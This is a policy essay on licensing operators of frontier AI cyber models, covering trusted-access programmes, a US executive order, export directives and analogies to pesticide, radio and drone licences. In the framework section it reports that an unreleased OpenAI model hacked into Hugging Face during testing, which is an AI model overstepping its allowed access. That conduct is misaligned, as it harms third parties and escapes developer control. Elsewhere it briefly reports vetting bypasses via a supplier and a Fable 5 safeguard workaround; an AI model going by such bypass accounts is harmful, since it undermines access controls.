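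OpenAI followed much the same procedure after correcting a technical fault in its own verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and asked their owners to verify again. It reviews the new applications under its current requirements and doesn't guarantee that anyone will get access back. Rechecking people was reasonable if the original checks were unreliable. But the users weren't at fault, and OpenAI could have given them time to verify again before removing their access, except where it had a specific reason for suspicion.

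### Where the checks have failed

In the best-known failure, a small group bypassed customer vetting in April 2026 and gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through the environment of an outside Anthropic supplier. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the breach to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group had used the model continuously since its release but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

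The group apparently still had access when the story came out, about two weeks after the launch. That is more worrying than the group getting in, because Anthropic was then giving the model to only a few dozen organisations and had relatively little activity to monitor. Seat limits and background checks for customers don't help if a supplier's staff can reach the same model, so a developer needs to apply similar rules to its own contractors.

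Anthropic has said that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that it has trouble detecting this without monitoring. Shared logins cause a milder version of the same problem. If six testers use one account, the developer can't tell whether a change in behaviour means the account was stolen or a different tester is using it, and the customer can't remove one tester without locking out the rest.

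The most common failure for operators is probably that safeguards stop work the developer has approved. OpenAI may block, slow or reroute an approved customer's request because it looks risky or is too ambiguous. OpenAI asks customers to report clearly defensive work that it has blocked, but tells them not to send secrets or details of targets. That is sensible, though it must make some mistakes harder to diagnose.

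A user may not be able to see what caused a block. In van de Meer's case, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped mid-session and an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. Van de Meer points out that Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so the trigger may be something the user never typed or saw. A tester whose files are full of malware samples could be blocked this way often, even after approval.

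### How a governance taxonomy rates licensing

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Chester, assessed 20 ways to govern AI models during use rather than during training. One is "per-deployment licensing and access control", which gives access only to identified, authorised customers under documented terms. Ansari rated it "currently deployable", the highest readiness rating.

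The rating means only that a major provider already runs the necessary technology. Ansari assesses separately how well each method withstands attack. The evidence, gathered in May 2026, consisted largely of ordinary account controls, such as OpenAI's usage tiers, which depended on how much a customer had paid. It shows that developers can restrict an account, but it does not show that they can choose the right accounts to trust.

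Ansari's ratings against different adversaries are more informative, and the table gives those for licensing. A deployer here is an organisation that runs or integrates the model, and a user is someone who sends it requests.

| Adversary's capability | Against a malicious deployer | Against a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adequate | Adequate |
| Medium | Partial | Adequate |
| High, such as a state | Inadequate | Partial |

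Licensing fails against a state-level deployer because a state can run a model on its own machines, where the developer has no account to close. None of the 20 methods was adequate in that case. Ansari considers licensing inapplicable to people who retrain a model, because retraining happens before deployment.

Ansari's ratings of licensing against users look a little generous. Ansari rates account identity and request tracing as only partly effective against a medium-capability user and inadequate against a highly capable one. Licensing depends on knowing who the user is, yet it scores one step higher in both cases. Some of the gap may be because a developer can close an account without knowing who is behind it, but the same person can come back under another name. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven methods and agreed exactly on five, but the ratings against adversaries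 appear to be Ansari's own judgement.

Ansari also raises a legal problem that the companies have mostly avoided because their customers agree to monitoring by contract. The law might treat a regulator's monitoring of individual requests more like surveillance of communications than like financial reporting. Ansari considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective.

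## How the US government came to influence who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules for their own programmes, but since June 2026 the US government has influenced who gets access. Officials now help review applications for Anthropic's top tier, and that summer they took part in much bigger decisions. Their influence comes partly from an executive order that asks developers to cooperate and partly from export-control law, which lets the government compel them to.

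### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers access to models, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic-intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. Agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's result without seeing the test. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

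The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to the Miami Herald. The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or settle who prevails if the developer and the government disagree about a customer. It gives only the aims of early access, which are secure innovation and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

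The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", not from the public release, as news reports often suggest. A covered model would therefore go first to the government, then to the partners, and later to everyone else, with no limit on how long the partners could have it to themselves. The order also doesn't say what happens if officials dislike what they find. Section 3 gives them no power to block a release, but it doesn't give the developer a clearance that would protect it from other action later.

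Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but Section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

Section 2 of the order also aims to spread access. It directs homeland security officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay for this.

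### The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of those other powers. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to far fewer customers.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to ensure compliance. A developer can't easily sort its users by nationality if it has never asked most of them for a passport.

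A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department administers export controls, which cover goods and technical information sent abroad. They can also cover "deemed exports", the sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that the controls could apply to a company's internal tools as well as direct logins, because a foreign employee might unknowingly use the model through those tools.

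The exact legal basis is less clear. Anthropic's statement refers only to "national security authorities". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the concern as "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to US national security. That phrase closely follows the wording of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department probably relied on.

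The facts behind the directive are also in dispute. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had gotten around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

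Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play the problem down, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, also questioned the government's action. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for it. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story. One expert can't speak for an industry, and officials may have known something that neither Stamos nor Anthropic did, but they gave outsiders no evidence to check.

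Anthropic faced an export directive a few days after releasing Fable, although the company said it had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. A developer that gives officials an early look under the new framework could still face a directive just as soon after release.

On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was the more restricted version. Restoring Mythos first makes some sense if officials were worried about people defeating the safeguards, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. In effect, the government restored access for some qualified operators before it restored consumer-grade access. It later lifted the restrictions on both models, after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against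 misuse of Fable's cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government wanted OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. The next day OpenAI released the model family, including its most capable member, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name.

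Accounts differ on who chose these customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI only gave the government a list, but it doesn't rule out that the government could remove names, which would give it control over access. The Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model, and PYMNTS also wrote that the White House had approved them.

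OpenAI went along with the request reluctantly, because it thought cooperation was the quickest way to a wide release. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman told employees much the same in a memo. But OpenAI also had its own reason to go slowly. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, but it acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

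GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. The delay was short for most customers, but it would be more serious if such previews became routine, because security firms outside the preview group would then get every new model later than their competitors inside it.

The preview drew objections from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objected to the restrictions themselves, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that they departed from Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. A public licence with clear rules might satisfy Trahan, but Sacks would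 probably object to it even more.

Sacks also conceded part of the government's case. Discussing Anthropic's warnings that spring, he said there was "some truth" to the concern about Mythos's cyber capabilities. Officials had a reason to act quickly, even if the evidence for their particular response was weak.

### Gold Eagle and the reports of July

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The government reportedly had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and made those decisions through a new programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) described Gold Eagle as a central body that would approve partners before they could join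 a model launch. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The White House, however, describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software flaws in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Companies and agencies report vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle coordinates checks and decides which vulnerabilities to fix first, and defenders receive the information they need to fix them. The announcement does not mention choosing who gets a model. The law firm K&L Gates says in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Gold Eagle carries out Section 2(d) of the order and leaves the process in Section 3 unchanged.

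The reports probably confused two parts of the order. The clearinghouse handles flaws, while Section 3 covers any joint choice of trusted partners. CNBC's sources may still have been right about the government's influence, which the GPT-5.6 preview had already shown. But the broadest claim, that officials approve every customer, doesn't fit Anthropic's October rules, which provide for joint review only in the top tier even though the lower tiers also include Mythos models.

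### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the administration went through the framework with a larger group, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

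Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which leaves out open models. It reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If so, the framework gives developers less guidance than the order suggested it would, since the order tied the designation to a threshold on a benchmark, though a secret one.

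The other reported terms mostly concern security. During the government's 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limited access for the developer's own employees. There is good reason to limit employees' access. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later reported three similar incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, noted that the OpenAI case involved an unreleased model. Vetting customers would not have prevented that incident, because it began during OpenAI's own testing.

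The sources briefed on the framework could not tell Axios who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. The uncertainty about foreign governments soon affected Britain, whose AI Security Institute had been testing American models. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) described reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models.

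The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark classified. If it published the test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and adversaries would learn which attacks worried US agencies most. But this argument doesn't apply to the conditions a bank has to meet to become a trusted partner, and the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process.

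Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan reported that smaller developers feared customers would come to prefer models the government had reviewed, which would favour the large companies involved.

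On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the full text and details of the scheme's participants, terms and legal authority. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) explains that it asked for a quick answer because officials were already reviewing new models. On 1 September it sued four government bodies to enforce the request. Eight days later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also asked for publication.

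Meanwhile, companies were trying to join the trusted-partner programme without knowing its rules. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that there were still no established criteria for trusted partners.

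### When a voluntary scheme works like a licence

Developers can legally ignore the framework, and the Congressional Research Service treats this as a possible gap in coverage because a major company could decline to participate. But *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a commentary published by Mondaq, suggests that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory" because companies that decline risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

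The June directive makes that risk concrete. It took effect the day it arrived, and Anthropic lost its two newest products before it had seen written evidence. Any developer deciding whether to cooperate must now consider that the same could happen to its own model. There is no public evidence that the directive was meant as a warning, but the government can influence developers without threatening them, because the agency asking for cooperation and the agency able to shut down a model belong to the same administration.

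By this standard, the GPT-5.6 preview came close to a licence. OpenAI restricted a finished product in a way it disliked because it expected that to be the surest way to a full release. The August framework is harder to judge without its text. It could fairly be called voluntary if a large developer released a covered model without offering it for review and officials took no action. If officials instead issued an export directive within the week, few developers would skip review again.

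The term "voluntary" describes only the developer's position. A bank that officials keep off the list didn't choose to take part in the framework, and it can't get the model early by opting out. For would-be operators, a jointly chosen list works like a licence whether or not the developer joined freely.

### What is missing from this licence

A small-town water company, the kind of organisation that Section 2 of the order is meant to help, might want early access to a covered model to check its control systems. It could ask the developer to propose it as a trusted partner, but neither of them could look up the conditions. If the company was refused, it might not learn whether the developer or the government had made the decision, or whether the reason was its security, its foreign ownership or a shortage of places. That would make it hard for the company to fix the problem.

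Section 5(c) of the order also states that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, and other laws may still offer a remedy, but a statutory licence would normally come with a right to challenge a refusal. A developer that receives an export directive has little more recourse. If the June directive was issued under the 2018 Act, Anthropic could not have used the ordinary route for challenging it in court, because that Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

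Anthropic's private programme publishes its evidence rules, and in this respect it looks more like a public licence than the government's process does. The water company could still be refused, but it would know which documents to prepare.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes filling part of the gap without changing who makes the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would consult the security agencies and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. Federally funded research centres would check the NSA's evaluation standards, because the NSA's director currently both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. These centres already have the necessary contracts and secure facilities, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

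Published criteria would help most applicants, but some refusals might rest on intelligence that officials can't reveal. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine those cases and tell the applicant only the result. Most refusals shouldn't need this secrecy. For example, officials could tell the water company that its remote logins were too weak without revealing how any model scored on a classified hacking test.

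## How operator licensing could be written into law

A statute could supply what the US government's process lacks, such as published conditions and a right to challenge a refusal. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, concluded that federal agencies could not build a full licensing system for advanced models with their existing powers, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Executive Order 14409 doesn't change this, because it disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

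### Four legal designs

Lawmakers could require developers to tier access, have a public authority issue permits to operators, rely on independent bodies to accredit operators, or protect developers who follow an approved standard.

| Design | What the developer must do | What the operator must do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to tier access | Withhold listed capabilities from anyone it hasn't vetted; keep records; report misuse | Satisfy the developer's checks | Define the capabilities, audit the vetting and fine developers that neglect it |
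| Public permit | Check for a valid permit before loosening safeguards | Apply to the authority, pass its tests and renew | Examine applicants, keep a register, hear appeals and revoke permits |
| Independent accreditation | Check for a recognised accreditation | Pass an assessment and pay for it | Approve and inspect the accrediting bodies |
| Legal protection | Follow the standard and keep proof | Meet the conditions in the standard | Approve the standard and keep it current; courts decide whether a developer followed it |

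A legal duty to tier access would change the least, since it would mostly make compulsory what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. It would suit the kind of law proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which would cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. However, a developer could be fined for approving a criminal but would face no penalty for refusing an honest tester. This would give it a strong incentive to review applications too strictly, even if that meant refusing thousands of legitimate people to stop a handful of malicious ones. The law could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to give reasons for refusals and publish how many they issue.

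The main question for a public permit is whether a developer must serve everyone who holds one. If the developer can still refuse, operators need its approval as well as the permit, but if it can't, it has to keep serving a customer whose requests look like an attack. A reasonable compromise would let the developer suspend a permit holder at once but require it to notify the authority, which would decide within days whether to uphold the suspension.

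Accreditation would save operators from proving the same things to each developer. Anthropic already accepts accreditations such as CREST from testing firms, so part of this system exists. But accrediting bodies earn fees from the firms they assess, and a lenient body may attract more firms. The regulator would have to inspect the accreditors and be willing to stop recognizing any that are too lenient.

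Since 2018, Ohio has let companies sued over a data breach defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognised security framework. A similar law could protect an AI developer if a tester it had properly vetted went on to attack a hospital. This would give developers a reason to vet carefully without requiring a new licensing agency, but it might leave the hospital with nobody to sue except the tester. Treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care, rather than as a complete defence, would be fairer to victims.

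Antitrust protection would also help developers work together. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for actions under a voluntary agreement approved by the president, and LawAI suggests that such agreements could support a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". Developers might use one to agree on common vetting rules, or to warn each other about customers they had banned. When LawAI wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so any such plan depends on Congress having kept Section 708 in force.

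The differences matter most to applicants who are refused. Under a tiering duty, a refused testing firm would have to complain to the developer unless the law provided another route. Under a permit system, it could appeal to the authority and then to a court. Under an accreditation system, it could try another accreditor. Legal protection for developers would give the firm no way to challenge the refusal unless the standard required an appeal process.

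### Restricted-use pesticides

The closest existing match for operator licensing is the US system for dangerous pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must register a pesticide before anyone can sell it, and the public can buy most products freely. If a product is too dangerous for general use but acceptable when competent people use it, EPA classifies it as *restricted use*. Only certified applicators may buy it, and only they or people under their direct supervision may apply it. EPA (2017) notes that certification allows it to register pesticides that it would otherwise have to keep off the market, and trusted access programmes for AI models rest on the same reasoning.

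The rules separate *private applicators*, who treat crops on land they own or rent, from *commercial applicators*, who mostly treat other people's property. This resembles Anthropic's distinction between internal use and managed services. Commercial applicators, like managed services, face the tougher requirements.

EPA sets minimum standards for pesticide applicators, and the states run the exams. In Pennsylvania, a private applicator takes a free 75-question test and pays $10 for the licence, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Types of Pesticide Applicators and Technicians*. A commercial applicator pays $50 for a core exam, $10 for an exam in each type of work and $40 a year for the licence. The pass mark is 70%, and candidates can retake the exams as often as they like. Commercial applicants must also work for a company with a pesticide business licence, so the state licenses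 both the person and the firm. An employer with an experienced certified applicator can train other staff and register them as technicians instead of sending them to the exams.

Federal rules require applicators to recertify at least every five years, through an exam, training or both. They also set a minimum age of 18, with an exception for 16-year-olds working on a farm under a parent or another close relative. A supervisor must be certified in the type of work being done and immediately reachable by the people doing it.

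Penalties under the U.S. Code depend on the type of user. A commercial applicator faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per offence, before adjustment for inflation. A private applicator faces up to $1,000, and normally only after a written warning or an earlier citation. Knowing violations are crimes, with up to a year in prison for commercial applicators and 30 days for private ones. The law treats an employee's violation as the employer's too. EPA must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, and can issue a warning instead if the person took due care or did no significant harm.

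### Does pesticide licensing work?

EPA's best-known figure comes from 2017, when it tightened the rules and predicted that the changes would prevent 54–68% of incidents involving restricted pesticides. It had read reports of 366 relevant incidents from 2008 to 2011 and judged that the new rules would have prevented 196 and might have prevented another 51. Nobody had yet tested that prediction. The incidents also happened under a decades-old certification system, so they show its limits as well as the room for improvement.

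EPA expected the changes to cost $31.3 million a year, more than the $13.2–24.3 million it estimated the avoided illnesses were worth. To justify the rule, it therefore relied on benefits it couldn't price, such as less chronic disease, and on the fact that many poisonings go unreported. The cost averaged only $25 a year for each private applicator and $46 for each commercial one.

Paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill in a single sip, has a stricter tier of its own. Uncertified workers may not handle it even under supervision, and certified applicators must repeat a special training course every three years. EPA's *Paraquat Dichloride Training for Certified Applicators* reports 17 deaths from accidental swallowing between 2000 and 2016, typically after someone had illegally poured the product into a drink container. EPA has received no reports of paraquat deaths since it introduced the training,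 but it introduced several other safety measures too, so the training may deserve only part of the credit.

The clearest failure involved methyl parathion, an insecticide for open fields. In the 1990s people sprayed it inside homes to kill cockroaches because it was cheap and lasted a long time. EPA's *Illegal Indoor Use of Methyl Parathion* (1997) reports that at least one of the sprayers, in Mississippi, held a private applicator's card and had bought the chemical legally. The card covered only crops, but nothing stopped the holder from using the chemical in homes. EPA and the states moved about 4,000 people out while crews decontaminated their homes. ATSDR, the federal agency for toxic substances and disease, reported more than 1,100 contaminated homes in one Mississippi county. According to the Maryland Department of Agriculture's *Beware of Fly-By-Night Companies Illegally Applying Pesticides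 in Homes*, misused farm pesticides contaminated more than 6,000 homes and businesses across four states.

Manufacturers responded by agreeing to change the product and the way shops sold it. They recalled unopened containers, gave the chemical a bad smell, and switched to tamper-resistant packaging that needs special equipment to open. Retailers had to record each buyer's name and the barcode of each purchase. The licence had controlled who could buy the chemical, while these measures made it harder to misuse or pass on after purchase. The comparable measures for AI are activity logs and constrained products, and this history is a good argument for requiring them along with vetting.

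### Amateur radio and commercial drones

Amateur radio licences in the US come in tiers, and operators get more frequencies as they pass harder exams. Drone rules can instead depend on why someone is flying, even when the machine is the same. A person who flies for fun needs only a free online safety test, but one who surveys roofs for money needs a remote pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

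| | Amateur radio | Commercial drones |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Radio rules, safety and electronics; 35 questions for each of the two lower classes and 50 for the top class | Airspace, weather and operating rules; 60 questions but no flying test |
| Other checks | Identity and past felony convictions | Identity, minimum age of 16 and a government security check |
| Who pays | The applicant; the government introduced a $35 fee in 2022, and volunteers run the exams | The applicant, who pays a testing company about $175 |
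| Renewal | Every ten years, without another exam | Free online training every two years |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or loss of the licence, and seizure of equipment | Suspension or loss of the certificate, and fines of up to $75,000 per violation |

Amateur radio exams are cheap to run because volunteers who already hold licences give them. Anyone can study the questions in advance. Experienced penetration testers could examine applicants for an operator licence in the same way, though they might be deciding whether to admit their own competitors.

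Drone pilots can apply for waivers to fly in ways the standard certificate doesn't allow, such as beyond their own line of sight, but they must explain how they will do it safely. Specialized Access is a little like this, since applicants have to list the work that Anthropic's lower tier blocks. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing many of these individual drone waivers with permits and certificates for companies. The proposal would make the company responsible for long-distance flights and would not require an individually certified pilot, which suits operations where software does most of the flying. Lawmakers would face a similar choice between licensing the tester and licensing the employer when an AI agent tests a network overnight.

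It is hard to say how much harm either licence prevents, because licensed users differ from unlicensed ones in many ways, and someone who sees a drone near an airport usually can't tell whether its pilot has a certificate. A licence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In 2022 US regulators proposed fining a licensed radio amateur $34,000 for allegedly transmitting on frequencies that crews were using to fight a wildfire in Idaho.

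### Where the comparison with software fails

All these exams are better at preventing accidents than crimes. EPA based its forecast on unintentional incidents, so the forecast, however accurate, doesn't cover a buyer who meant to poison someone. An operator licence in security has to keep out people who know what they are doing and would probably pass the exam. The pesticide system's identity check, sales record and threat of prison are more useful for that.

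A pesticide also comes with a label that lists the only legal ways to use it. Nobody could write such a label for a general AI model. Even a short list of permitted security tasks wouldn't settle whether a particular test had the system owner's consent.

The product also changes much faster. Methyl parathion has the same effect a year after someone buys it, but OpenAI has replaced the models in its top tier several times in 2026. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators can't test an AI system once and foresee every tool and setting it will be used with, and calls for continuous evaluation during real use. The same reasoning applies to operators. A tester who qualified when models could write simple exploits might not be ready to supervise one that runs an attack on its own, so a ten-year licence like the radio amateur's would be far too long.

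Hosted software is easier to supervise than pesticide use in one respect, because a developer can log every request and cut off access in minutes, while EPA can't see what happens inside a barn. The developer loses this advantage once the model's output leaves the server. An exploit can be copied and shared indefinitely, unlike a stolen drum of pesticide, which eventually runs out.

### Where current law and proposals fit

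The EU AI Act regulates deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, but does not require them to get a permit before they start. Article 26 requires deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents and, in many cases, tell people when they use the system to make decisions about them. Deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

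Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Some other high-risk systems have until 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

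Even then, the duties won't apply to much of what trusted access programmes cover. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk list covers AI that helps keep services such as electricity and water running safely. It probably doesn't cover a tester who uses Claude to attack a power company's network with permission. The Act comes closer to requiring tiered access in its separate rules for general-purpose models, under which developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers could reduce these risks by restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, but the Act doesn't require them to use this method.

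A proposal for an "AI driver's licence" goes much further and would require users of advanced AI to pass a course first. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Companies that offer advanced AI would be legally required to check their customers' licences. The course and exam would take about five to twelve hours, and a single class of licence would cover every model.

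The proposal uses the EU's high-risk category to decide who needs a licence, but that category is a poor fit for its aim. A teacher who used AI to grade exams might have to take the course, while a hacker who used a general model to write malware might not. The proposal also leaves out background checks to keep the licence cheap and quick to introduce, even though one of its main goals is to reduce malicious use. A short course could prevent some careless mistakes, but it would do little to deter criminals unless having to give their real names put them off.

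*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligent AI, proposes three kinds of public licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and data centres would need one to run computing hardware above a set capacity. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an *application licence* and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. The regulator would automatically approve applications that closely resembled ones it had already licensed and added no significant capability. Regulated companies could fund the regulator through fees.

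The application licence covers products, so a firm that built a vulnerability scanner would need one but a tester who used the model directly might not. Anthropic's programme works almost the other way round, vetting the tester first and only then considering products. ControlAI would also let the regulator ban AI systems from accessing outside networks "even with authorisation" if it judged the practice unsafe by design. That power could rule out AI penetration testing that a system's owner had agreed to, depending on how the regulator used it.

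Others would regulate uses rather than the underlying model, because the same model can do both harmless and dangerous tasks. Ordinary conversation would carry few duties, decisions about jobs or loans would carry more, and the law would restrict the most hazardous functions to licensed facilities and verified operators. This approach is closest to a public permit. It would leave most users alone, but developers would still have to recognise hazardous uses, so the law would depend on the same imperfect filters they use now.

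### Objections and replies

#### Free expression

US courts have protected some computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A law requiring a permit to ask a model for code might therefore face a challenge as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Private developers don't have this problem when they refuse customers on their own initiative, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

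The best reply is that a permit can target what a service does instead of what people say. The *Junger* court accepted that code also has a function, which can matter when a court weighs national security against speech. Requiring a permit to run exploits against live systems with a model would be fairly easy to defend on this basis. A permit that controlled who could read answers about virology would be much harder to defend, because those answers are mostly facts and explanations.

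In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship system because it lacked safeguards such as a quick decision by a court. An AI permit that affected speech would probably need short deadlines, clear criteria and fast judicial review. The "sole discretion" that Anthropic reserves in its contract would be a serious weakness in a statute.

#### Due process

Since *Bell v. Burson* (1971), US authorities have generally had to offer a fair procedure before they take away a driver's licence, because people may depend on it for their living. A professional tester could say the same about an operator permit. Because an attacker could complete an attack while waiting for a hearing, the law could allow immediate suspension in an emergency and require a hearing soon afterwards.

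Pesticide law is also unusual in that users can be entitled to compensation for stock they still hold when EPA suspends and then cancels a pesticide's registration. An AI law might similarly give operators refunds when a regulator withdraws a capability they have already paid for.

#### Capture by incumbents

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues against licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He draws on his experience overseeing more than three million radio licences. Broadcasters were supposed to serve the public in return for theirs, but over time the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those obligations. Wheeler concludes that licences protected the companies that held them, and he prefers standards that apply to everyone, enforced by a dedicated agency.

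Wheeler was writing about licences for large AI developers. The broadcasting example depends partly on scarcity. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so one company's licence keeps another out. But the FCC can give an amateur licence to everyone who passes the exam. An operator permit could work the same way if the law set no quota and the authority had enough staff to process applications.

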